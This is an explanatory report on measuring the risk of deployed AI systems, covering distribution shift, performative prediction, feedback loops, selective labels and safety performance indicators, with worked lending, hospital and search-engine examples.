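# Measuring the risk of AI systems in use, and how those systems change the data they were trained for

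## What risk measurement means and what training takes for granted

Measuring the risk of an AI system means estimating the average loss or harm it causes per case. A case might be a loan application, a hospital scan or a question to a chatbot. Developers usually make the estimate before release by running the system on examples whose answers they already know. They then rely on it during deployment, when the system is in full or partial use. The estimate stays accurate if the cases in deployment resemble the test examples. Outside events may change the cases, as when a recession puts borrowers out of work. The system itself may also change them. For example, a bank that charges higher interest to people its model rates as risky makes their loans harder to repay.

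### Risk as average loss

Write X for the inputs to a model (an applicant's income and payment history, say), Y for the outcome, meaning what actually happened in the case, and f(X) for the model's output. A loss function puts a number on how bad the output f(X) was, given the outcome Y. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use the standard definition of risk as expected loss:

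R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

The E stands for expectation, an average over every case the model could meet, in which common cases count for more than rare ones. The distribution of the data is how often each combination of inputs and outcomes occurs. A model's risk is therefore defined only for a particular distribution and loss function.

Suppose a bank tests a model on ten loans, all of which it granted so that it could see how each one ended. The model outputs a probability of default, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as a prediction of default. The table shows three scores for each prediction. The error is 1 if the prediction is wrong. The cost is $5,000 for a default the model missed and $1,000 for a good customer the bank would have turned away. The last column is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with default counted as 1 and repayment as 0.

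| Loan | Predicted probability of default | Prediction | Outcome | Error | Cost | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | repays | repaid | 0 | $0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.1 | repays | repaid | 0 | $0 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.2 | repays | repaid | 0 | $0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.2 | repays | defaulted | 1 | $5,000 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.3 | repays | repaid | 0 | $0 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.3 | repays | repaid | 0 | $0 | 0.09 |
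| 7 | 0.4 | repays | repaid | 0 | $0 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.6 | defaults | defaulted | 0 | $0 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.7 | defaults | repaid | 1 | $1,000 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.8 | defaults | defaulted | 0 | $0 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | | 0.2 | $600 | 0.173 |

If both mistakes had involved good customers, the error rate would have stayed at 0.2 while the average cost fell to $200. To choose which column to track, the bank has to decide what counts as harm, and it can't settle that with statistics.

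### Training, held-out tests and the same-distribution assumption

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its average loss on a set of past cases is small. That average understates the risk because the model has partly fitted chance features of those cases. So developers instead compute the average loss on data held out from training. According to MLweb's online introduction *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, this average is an estimate of risk only if the held-out cases are independent of everything that went into building the model, including the choice of its settings.

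If the ten loans above are such a sample, the bank can estimate its error rate at 20%, but only very roughly. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n cases is √(p(1−p)/n), or 13 percentage points for these ten loans. With 1,000 loans and the same measured rate, it would be 1.3 points, and the bank could put the true rate between about 17.5% and 22.5% with 95% confidence.

That interval covers only the chance variation in which cases were held out. It assumes that future cases will be drawn independently from the same distribution as the held-out ones. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online machine-learning textbook, calls this the default assumption for the problems it treats. If next year's applicants resemble those in the test, the model will misjudge one in five of them. The held-out test cannot check whether they will, because developers usually split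 one dataset to get both the training and test samples.

The same chapter gives the example of a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, even on samples held out from training. But the groups also differed in age, hormones, diet and much else, so the score would have meant very little for real patients, where the test would have to distinguish sick men from healthy men of similar age.

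For language models, the test sample is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of questions. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on those questions, from generalized accuracy, the score a model would get across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the benchmark is only a sample of that population, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy still relies on the same-distribution assumption, which fails if users ask other kinds of questions.

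### Three ways the distribution can shift

A difference between the distribution in training and the one met in use is a distribution shift. What a shift does to a model depends on which part of the distribution moves, and a simpler version of the bank makes the arithmetic easy. Of 1,000 applicants in its training data, 800 have steady incomes, and 80 of those default. The other 200 have irregular incomes, and 120 of those default. The model predicts repayment for everyone with a steady income and default for everyone else, so it is wrong about 80 people in each group, or 16% of the total. (Assume that the bank learns every outcome. Real lenders do not, since a refused applicant leaves no repayment record.)

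Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and outcomes the same. Suppose half of next year's 1,000 applicants have irregular incomes, and steady and irregular earners each default at the same rate as before. The model would then make 50 errors among the 500 steady earners and 200 among the 500 irregular earners, so its overall error rate would rise to 25%.

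Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs while defaulters as a group, and repayers as a group, look the same as before. The textbook chapter recommends the idea for cases where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms; a lending example is more contrived. Suppose a rival lender, with information this bank lacks, lures away 500 of the 800 applicants who would have repaid, taking the same share of repayers from each income group. Defaulters now make up 40% of the remaining 500 applicants instead of 20%, and the model is wrong about 110 of the 500, or 22%.

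Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, so that the same inputs lead to different outcomes. If steady earners begin to default at 25% and nothing else changes, the error rate rises to 28%. The applications look the same as before, so a bank that monitors only its inputs will not notice the shift. Changing a definition can also cause concept shift. If the bank starts to count a loan as defaulted after 60 days of missed payments instead of 90, the relation changes even though no borrower has behaved differently.

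| Distribution | Irregular incomes | Default rate, steady | Default rate, irregular | Error rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20% | 10% | 60% | 16% | $480 |
| Shift in inputs | 50% | 10% | 60% | 25% | $450 |
| Shift in outcome frequency | 30% | 23% | 80% | 22% | $860 |
| Shift in relation | 20% | 25% | 60% | 28% | $1,080 |

The categories can be hard to tell apart. In the story of the rival lender, the default rate among steady earners more than doubles, and an analyst who looked only at that figure would conclude that the relation had changed. A real shift can also belong to more than one category. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of an epidemic, in which a disease becomes more common while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms.

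### Harmless and harmful shifts

When irregular incomes become more common, the error rate in the table rises by nine points, but the average cost falls from $480 to $450. The cost falls because the bank now sees fewer steady earners, and the defaulters among them are the expensive ones to miss. Whether this shift is harmful therefore depends on the loss we choose. Even a change in the relation can be harmless. If irregular earners defaulted at 70% instead of 60%, the model would be right more often, because it predicts default for all of them, and its error rate would drop to 14%.

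In their method, Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift harmful only if risk in use exceeds risk on the original distribution by more than a tolerance fixed in advance, and benign otherwise. In one experiment, they trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, fed it distorted ones, and tested whether the error rate had risen by 10%. Only moving the digit within the frame consistently harmed the network's performance, though to a human eye it is arguably the mildest of the distortions they tried. In another experiment, they added three strengths of artificial fog to photographs of objects. Only the thickest fog consistently harmed the performance of a system that outputs a set of candidate labels for each photograph.

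These results come from artificial distortions and small image models, so they don't show how often shifts in lending or medicine are harmless. They are still a good reason not to raise an alarm at every change in the data, and not to judge by eye which changes matter.

### Shifts from outside and shifts the system causes

The classification so far ignores where a shift comes from. A recession comes from outside, since it would have happened whether or not the bank used a model. The same is true of the slow economic trends in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), which change the make-up of a population and so shift the inputs from one year to the next.

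In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that estimates an elevated risk of default and responds by charging a high interest rate, which raises the risk further. They call such predictions performative. Performativity is the effect of a system's outputs on the data it has to predict or respond to.

Shifts that a system causes can take the same statistical forms as shifts from outside. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) models a shift in inputs, in which a lender sets interest rates by predicted risk. Safer borrowers are more sensitive to the rate and tend to leave, so the remaining pool grows riskier, but the chance of default at any given risk score stays the same. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) describes a shift in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The scores stay fixed, but the loan itself changes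 the borrower's prospects, improving them if the cash covers a temporary shortfall or worsening them if the debt becomes a burden. This shift affects only applicants whose loan decision changes. If a loan adds five percentage points to the chance of default, and a looser threshold lets in a further 10% of applicants, the overall default rate rises by half a percentage point.

Borrowers may also respond to the model on purpose. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, consider this harder to fix than the interest-rate effect, which a bank could perhaps handle by predicting default separately for each rate. The textbook chapter describes a hypothetical lender whose data link Oxford shoes to repayment and sneakers to default. Once the lender bases its decisions on footwear, every applicant wears Oxfords, but they are no more creditworthy than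 before.

Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, measured how a lender's pricing and job loss each affected default among the same borrowers. A Mexican bank randomly assigned 144,000 cardholders to different terms for 26 months, with annual interest rates from 15% to 45%. Cutting the rate by 30 percentage points lowered default by 2.5 points, from a base of 19%, and had no effect among the newest borrowers. Central bank regulators had predicted a fall of 8.6 points. Losing a job raised default by 7.6 points over 18 months, about seven times the effect of the rate change over the same period.

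The self-caused effect exists, but in this population it was much smaller than both the outside effect and what experts expected. The bank set its rates at random, not from a model's predictions, so the trial measures only how interest rates affect default. A model that moved rates by a few points would presumably have had a smaller effect.

The two causes can look identical in the bank's records. Steady earners who start to default at 25% may have lost their jobs, or they may be struggling with the bank's new rates. Lower rates would undo the damage in the second case but help much less in the first. If the bank simply retrained its model on the new defaults, it might raise its rates again and make the second case worse.

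### Why one measurement before release is not enough

A test before release cannot include a recession that has not happened yet. It also cannot include shifts that the system itself will cause, because the system has not yet acted on anyone. The test data reflect decisions made by an earlier model or by loan officers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the original paper, note that such data generally provide no information about how a different model would perform once deployed.

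Official bodies have reached much the same view from practice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops and a literature review, argues that most evaluations before release take place in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world dynamics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that such testing cannot anticipate every way a system may fail.

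A careful pilot would catch some of this, but it can't replace measuring in use. It is an early instance of it, since a pilot puts the system into partial use, which Rao and colleagues count as deployment. Effects can also change sign after a pilot ends. The Mexican trial doubled the minimum monthly payment for some cardholders. Default rose by 0.8 points during the 26 months, then ended up one point lower in the years after the experiment, possibly because those borrowers had built up less debt. An analyst who measured only at the end of the trial would have got the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

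Measuring risk during deployment takes several steps, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Trace how the system's outputs can change the people, prices and records that supply its later data.
2. Choose the measures, including the loss function and the increase in risk that the operator will tolerate.
3. Collect outcomes, including some for cases that the system's own decisions would otherwise hide.
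4. Test whether risk has risen beyond the tolerance, with a method that stays valid when somebody checks it every day.
5. Find the cause, and in particular separate the system's own effects from outside change.
6. Respond by retraining the system, restricting its use or withdrawing it.

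## How a system's actions change the data it meets

Developers cannot observe how people will respond to a new system before its release, but they can work out where those responses could affect the data by following a single case from the model's output to the record it leaves. At a bank, for example, the model's score for a loan applicant goes to a pricing team, which sets an interest rate. The applicant accepts the offer or goes elsewhere. If the bank makes the loan, a repayment record builds up over the next few years, and an engineer may later train a new model on it. The model can change the data at each of these steps.

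### Actions that change the outcome

When people act on a model's output, they change what happens next. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, and the prediction turns out wrong. Such a prediction is called self-negating, or self-defeating. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies as predicted, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling.

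A self-fulfilling forecast can also hide later progress in treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a lower chance for certain stem-cell transplant patients, so the hospital stops offering them ECMO, and their survival may worsen as a result. If ECMO later improves enough to help these patients, the hospital will not find out because it no longer gives them the treatment.

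A gap between predictions and outcomes that opens soon after release, mainly in cases where the output changed what staff did, suggests that the system is changing its own data. For example, if a hospital's readmissions fall among patients just above the risk threshold for follow-up care but not among those just below it, the follow-up care is the likely reason. The hospital can make this comparison only if it has stored the predictions, which many datasets omit.

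Updating a model can cause the same problem. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study a simple case in which each outcome shifts by α times the prediction. An analyst fits a new model to data from a period when the bank used one pricing model, but the bank has since switched to another. With squared loss, the analyst's model has an extra error of α² times the average squared difference between the two pricing models' predictions. If α is 0.2 and the predictions differ by 0.1 for everyone, the extra error is 0.0004. If they differ by 0.3, it is nine times as large, so small updates add much less error than large ones, at least when the effect is this regular.

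### People who adapt to the system

People who know or guess what a system rewards may change what they show it. A patient who learns that high-risk patients get extra care might exaggerate symptoms at the discharge interview, as Fybish and Susnjak suggest. Researchers call this strategic classification. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the usual model, in which a person with inputs x moves to the new inputs x′ that maximise

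u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the internal numbers set during training. The function u is the benefit the person gets from the model's response to x′, and c is the cost of moving from x to x′.

Suppose a bank approves applicants who score 600 or more, approval is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and raising a score by k points costs k² dollars. An applicant at 569 would pay $961 to reach 600, but one at 568 would not pay the required $1,024. Everyone from 569 to 599 therefore moves to exactly 600, and nobody below 569 moves.

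When applicants raise their scores to reach a lending threshold of 600, applications pile up just above it and thin out just below it. If the new arrivals at 600 default as often as people in the 570s and 580s used to, they have raised their scores without becoming less likely to default.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the standard model implies sharp jumps in behaviour that often don't match what people do. Applicants may also take years to learn what a lender rewards. Some adaptation involves no gaming. For example, when a navigation app recommends a side road, drivers take the advice, and if enough of them do, the side road becomes the slow one.

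### Decisions about who appears in the data

A system can change the data without changing any outcome, because its decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. The bank with 1,000 applicants predicted default for all 200 people with irregular incomes. If it refuses them all, it never learns that 80 would have repaid. It records only the 80 mistakes among the 800 steady earners, an error rate of 10%, although the true rate across all applicants is still 16%. Statisticians call the recorded outcomes selective labels because earlier decisions determined which ones could be observed.

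The mix of people in the data can change too. Fybish and Susnjak describe a sampling feedback loop, in which decisions shrink a group's share of the data with each round of training until, in extreme cases, the group disappears. If half of the bank's irregular earners stop applying each year while the 800 steady earners continue, the irregular group falls from 20% of applicants to 11% after one year and 6% after two. The next model is trained on fewer examples of the people who were rejected, and errors about them barely affect its average loss.

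To detect this, the bank should compare the mix of people with recorded outcomes to the mix of applicants, and the mix of applicants to the population it means to serve. It needs to keep refused applications for the first comparison. For the second, it needs outside data on the population, because its files don't include people who never apply.

### Outputs that return as training data

Retraining carries these effects into the next model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it a data feedback loop when a model's outputs get into later training sets and so influence later models. A video platform's users watch what its recommender shows them, and the next version learns from what they watched. A crime model can likewise affect later training data by directing the patrols that produce police records. A language model can do so through the text it writes or the answers its users approve.

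*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates the loop with several recommenders and real datasets. With a fixed rate of use, the variety of items each person consumed fell over time for every recommender and dataset. But a loop can also improve a system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), based on a field experiment, describes an intervention that gave a recommender new data about its users. The data let it correct earlier estimates of their preferences that were wrong.

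Models can also change the data used to test them. Some developers build dynamic benchmarks by adding cases that current models get wrong to the test set. The hope, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, is that models will keep improving by learning from their mistakes. But a lower score on the new version may only mean that the test got harder.

The sign of a data feedback loop is a growing share of training records that the system wrote, selected or showed to people. Operators can calculate that share only if they label each record with its origin, and labeling records from the start is much easier than reconstructing their origins later.

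### The distribution map and performative risk

Perdomo and colleagues describe all of these effects with one function, the distribution map. For a model with parameters θ, the map gives D(θ), the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying that model. The model's performative risk is its average loss on that distribution:

PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is a case, which consists of an input and its outcome. Changing θ here changes the cases as well as the loss on each one, whereas in ordinary training it changes only the loss. The developer usually doesn't know D(θ) before deploying the model.

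Their example of a biased coin makes the consequences easy to calculate. The coin's bias depends on an input X, which is either +1 or −1, and on the prediction itself. To read it as a lending problem, let +1 mean an irregular income, −1 a steady one, and heads a default. Without any feedback, the chance of default is 0.5 + μX. The model outputs 0.5 + θX. Once the bank uses it, the chance of default becomes

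0.5 + μX + εθX

where ε is the strength of the feedback. A positive ε makes predictions self-fulfilling, and a negative one makes them self-defeating.

Suppose μ = 0.2 and θ = 0.2, so the model is exactly right before deployment. Its expected squared error is p(1−p), where p is the true chance of default, plus the squared gap between p and the model's prediction. The first term is the error that would remain even for someone who knew p.

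| | Before deployment | In use, self-fulfilling (ε = 0.2) | In use, self-defeating (ε = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted default, irregular / steady | 70% / 30% | 70% / 30% | 70% / 30% |
| Actual default, irregular / steady | 70% / 30% | 74% / 26% | 66% / 34% |
| Unavoidable error, p(1−p) | 0.2100 | 0.1924 | 0.2244 |
| Squared gap from the prediction | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Risk | 0.210 | 0.194 | 0.226 |

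In the self-fulfilling case, 40 more of every 1,000 irregular earners default, perhaps because the bank charges them more, yet the bank's measured risk improves from 0.210 to 0.194. In the self-defeating case, 40 fewer of every 1,000 default, perhaps because the bank gives them extra help and neglects everyone else, and measured risk gets worse. The predictions are off by four percentage points in both cases, but the bank's actions made defaults easier to predict in the first case and harder in the second.

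Measured risk can therefore fall because the system has changed people's outcomes, and some of those people may be worse off. Squared error measures how closely predictions match outcomes, so the bank has to look at default rates in each group to find out whether borrowers are doing better. It should also check calibration by comparing predicted with actual rates, which would reveal the four-point gap in either case.

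### Accurate medical models that harm patients

The same problem can make a harmful medical model look successful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) begins with a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them with radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who would have benefited.

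The usual measure of a model's accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An example with invented numbers shows what happens to this measure. Suppose half of the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. With radiotherapy, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive six months. Without radiotherapy, the fast group's survival rate falls to 30%.

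The model's AUC rises from 0.60 before deployment to 0.70 afterwards because the gap between the two groups' survival rates has widened. The hospital's monitoring report therefore shows a more accurate model, even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours now die within six months.

An improvement in patients' health can lower the AUC in the same way. Suppose a clinic that had given nobody a preventive drug starts giving it to patients whom a model rates at high risk of a heart attack. Their heart attack rate falls from 30% to 20%, while the rate in the equally large low-risk group stays at 10%. Because the two rates are now closer, the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.60. If the clinic withdrew the model because of that drop, it would end a policy that prevented heart attacks.

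Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a deliberately simple setting. Treatment, outcome and the patient feature each take only two values. Before the model arrived, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under those conditions only one of the two groups gets different treatment, so the change in AUC shows whether that group did better or worse:

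| Patients treated under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high predicted risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high predicted risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy hospital is in the first row and the clinic is in the last. A model with a high AUC on historical data can still cause harm, because the result depends on how well the treatment works for the patients whose care changes. The earlier records don't contain that information, because a hospital that treated everyone has no data on untreated patients.

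Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on historical data and stays calibrated in use, then for every group either the treatment has not changed or the change has no effect, so the model has not helped patients. The model in the radiotherapy example does not stay calibrated. It predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but 30% survive. The hospital would see from this gap that something was wrong, although a change unrelated to the model could also cause it.

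Few hospitals treat everyone or no one, and few models use a single yes-or-no feature, but van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complicated settings to later work. They calculated results over a range of assumed treatment effects and found harmful cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effect. They used no patient data, so their work doesn't show how common such harmful models are.

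After a model is deployed, a high AUC isn't necessarily a good sign or a low one a bad sign. To interpret it, the hospital also needs to know whom it treated before deployment, whom it treats now and how each group has fared. The table can help a hospital evaluate a model it has already deployed without a proper trial. For new models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers get access, then comparing outcomes between patients whose caregivers have access and those whose caregivers don't.

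### Learning and steering

A developer can lower performative risk by predicting existing outcomes better, or by changing the outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two ways with a piece of algebra. Let φ be the model now in use, and write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of a new model θ on the data that φ brings about. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's loss under current conditions, and they call reducing it "learning". The bracket is the change in loss when the data moves from D(φ) to D(θ), which they call "steering". The equation is true by definition, since the first term cancels, but it shows that a test before release leaves out the bracketed change.

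In the self-fulfilling version of the coin, suppose the current model φ assigns everyone a 50% risk. Default rates are then 70% and 30%. The new model with θ = 0.2 has a loss of 0.210 on those data, and steering adds −0.016, for a total loss of 0.194.

A model that exaggerates, with θ = 1/3, predicts default rates of 83% and 17%. On current data its loss is 0.228, so a developer would reject it in favour of the accurate model. In use, however, it pushes the actual rates to 77% and 23%, and its loss falls to 0.183. Perdomo and colleagues' formula for the best possible model, μ/(1−2ε), gives exactly 1/3, so no other value of θ does better.

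The model with the lowest performative risk is therefore one that overstates irregular earners' risk of default and causes more of them to default. A bank could choose this model without intending that result, if it tested several models on live customers and kept the one with the lowest squared error. Minimising performative risk is a good aim only if the loss function includes what happens to the people affected.

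How much a firm can change the data its system meets depends on the firm's reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a traffic service that millions of drivers use with one that has a smaller market share and so affects the roads less. A related measure, performative power, is the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by choosing among a given set of actions. A firm with no performative power can only adapt to existing conditions.

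### Effects measured in real use

Some of the clearest field evidence comes from search engines. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them. For each new search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two results, or hid the advertisements or shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short for users to notice. Over five months, 85 participants produced about 57,000 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

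When the extension moved Google's first result down one place, the share of searches in which people clicked on it fell from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut the share by 27 percentage points. Advertisements and boxes added to the effect. On the 3.2% of searches where a shopping box normally appeared, moving the first result down one place, combined with the advertisements and boxes, reduced its clicks by 66%.

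In every arrangement the researchers tried, the first result got the most clicks on average. If a search engine treated clicks as a direct measure of quality, they would therefore seem to confirm whatever order it already used. Clicks still partly reflected quality, since Google's original first result got more clicks in the top position than other results did when placed there.

The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and email, so the sample does not represent all users. But the European Commission reported an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the UK. Both figures measure clicks, so they don't show whether users ended up with worse information or what would have happened after retraining.

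The figure for advertising is smaller in absolute terms. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier observational study in which placing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per showing, or 21% of the second slot's average rate of about 0.023.

Large platforms can measure such effects much more precisely. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a Netflix experiment that randomly divided users into eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles of a certain kind, such as films or scripted shows, in place of others. The changes in exposure were comparable to those in Netflix's routine tests of its recommender. Firms of this size evidently already run experiments that could measure how their systems change behaviour, though they run them for other reasons.

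In lending, the Mexican credit card trial comes closest to such an experiment.

Most of the other evidence comes from simulation. Kehrenberg and colleagues found that most research on performative prediction takes a real, fixed dataset and adds an invented rule for how people respond. They know of no work that has recorded a real distribution map by deploying a series of models and collecting the data that resulted from each. Such a dataset would cover only the models deployed, and collecting it could be slow, expensive or unethical. The few studies with real data mostly examine predictions that change outcomes but not inputs. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe many models of how people might adapt strategically, but hardly any measurements of their actual behavior.

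Even a proper experiment can miss an effect if it has too few cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, test for performativity by deliberately varying the predictions and comparing the outcomes. In some settings, they had too few varied predictions to detect an effect that was there. By a rough calculation for the coin example, a bank would need about 2,000 borrowers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in default from 70% to 74% at the usual 5% significance level. A small hospital or lender may never have that many comparable cases, so finding no effect would be only weak evidence that none exists.

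### What the distribution map leaves out

The basic formalism assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, regardless of which model came before or how long people have had to respond. The Mexican trial gives reason to doubt this assumption, since the effect of the higher minimum payment changed direction after the trial ended.

One extension replaces the map with a rule that also depends on the previous period's distribution. In a simple version that Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, a fixed fraction of the population responds in each period and the rest stays the same. If a fifth of the remaining borrowers in the self-fulfilling coin example respond each month, measured risk is 0.207 after one month, 0.198 after six and 0.195 after a year. A bank that checked only after the first month would see a fifth of the eventual change.

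A system's effect on the data it meets also depends on how many people it reaches. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider a routing app that a company tests in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. Suppose a congested main road takes 30 minutes and a side road takes 20, plus one minute for every 100 cars the app sends there. With 100 pilot users, the side road takes 21 minutes and the app's advice is good. With 2,000 users, it takes 40 minutes, longer than the main road did. In the worst case that Rodemann and colleagues analyse, people's behaviour makes the predictions accurate for the pilot group but wrong for the wider population.

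They also find a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. Their example is a job centre that uses predicted unemployment to decide who gets training. As it assigns more people to training, the mathematical guarantee on how well its model will work elsewhere weakens.

The formalism also lets the distribution depend on a model's exact parameters, which is more detail than necessary because most people see only the model's outputs. Yet it leaves out how an organisation uses those outputs. If a hospital moves its treatment threshold, it changes who gets treated, and therefore the data, even if the model stays the same. The formalism omits outside events too. A recession would change the bank's D(θ) next year even if borrowers responded to the model in the same way.

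A developer can still trace the routes before release, but the description should cover the threshold, the staff's instructions and the number of people affected, as well as the model.

### A register of assumptions

The result of the tracing can fit on one page. For the bank's lending model, it might look like this:

| What training takes for granted | How the system could make it false | Sign to look for |
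|---|---|---|
| The chance of default does not depend on the score | The score sets the interest rate, which changes the chance of default | Default departs from predictions soon after release, mainly where rates changed |
| An input means the same as it did in the training data | Applicants change what they report in order to pass | Applications pile up just above the threshold, but those borrowers repay no better than before |
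| Cases with recorded outcomes resemble all applicants | Refused applicants leave no repayment record, and some stop applying | The mix of recorded loans drifts away from the mix of applications, or applications from the population served |
| Training records do not depend on earlier models | Earlier decisions and outputs enter the next training set | The share of records that the system wrote, selected or displayed grows with each retraining |
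| Effects in a pilot will be the same at full scale | More people respond, and they affect one another | Errors grow as the system reaches more users |

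## Choosing what to measure and collecting the outcomes

Each row of the bank's register ends with a sign to look for. To notice that sign, the bank must measure it regularly and decide beforehand which result calls for action. An indicator is a quantity that an operator tracks during deployment because it is relevant to a stated safety claim. Each indicator needs a unit, a data source, an alarm level and a named person who must act when the figure passes that level.

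### From a safety claim to an indicator

The idea is well developed for self-driving vehicles. The safety standard UL 4600 covers autonomous vehicles and other products that run without human supervision, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). A manufacturer that follows the standard writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The standard also requires safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that these indicators link the safety case to data from operation, which can reveal protections that don't work as planned.

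*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines a safety performance indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to one claim in the safety case. If the indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is false and the manufacturer has to revise the safety case. A figure such as "camera 1 misses 1% of objects" is not enough, because whether 1% is acceptable depends on the vehicle's other sensors. Smooth cornering doesn't qualify either, since it may have little to do with crashes.

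Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as one sensor failing to detect a pedestrian. Leading indicators give earlier warning and more data, but they are useful only if the events they count do lead to harm.

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) built a leading indicator for software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.7%. In use, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones that the detector missed in each video frame and records a violation if that share exceeds a threshold. Confidence in the detector rises slowly while there are no violations and drops immediately when one occurs. Herd and Heinemann chose this rule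 over a standard Bayesian update because they wanted a prompt reaction to danger.

The monitor ran in a driving simulator, which has the position of every cone. There is no such record for a real road, so a carmaker would need another way to find the cones its car missed, such as having people check a sample of the footage.

The table applies the same approach to the bank, which in this example also runs a chatbot for customers behind on payments. The alarm levels are invented.

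| Claim | Indicator and unit | Data source | Alarm level | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved borrowers can usually repay | Defaults per 100 approved loans, 12 months after issue | Repayment records | More than 12 | Head of credit risk, who can tighten approvals |
| Approved borrowers can usually repay (early warning) | Missed first payments per 100 new loans | Payment system | More than 3 | Head of credit risk |
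| The model refuses few people who would repay | Likely repayers per 100 refused applicants | A small random sample of approvals | More than 50 | Lending product manager, who can change the threshold |
| The chatbot rarely gives harmful advice | Harmful answers per 100,000 conversations, and per week | Human review of conversations | More than 4 per 100,000, or more than 50 a week | Duty manager, who can switch the chatbot off |

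The first alarm level is set high enough that chance alone will rarely trigger it. Steady earners defaulted at 10% in the training data. If the bank approves 800 of them and the true rate is still 10%, there is about a 3% chance that more than 12% will default. A lower alarm level would catch smaller increases but cause more false alarms. Checking the figure repeatedly would also cause more false alarms. The choice of level also depends on how much the bank loses from defaults. At $5,000 per default, each extra percentage point among 800 borrowers costs the bank $40,000.

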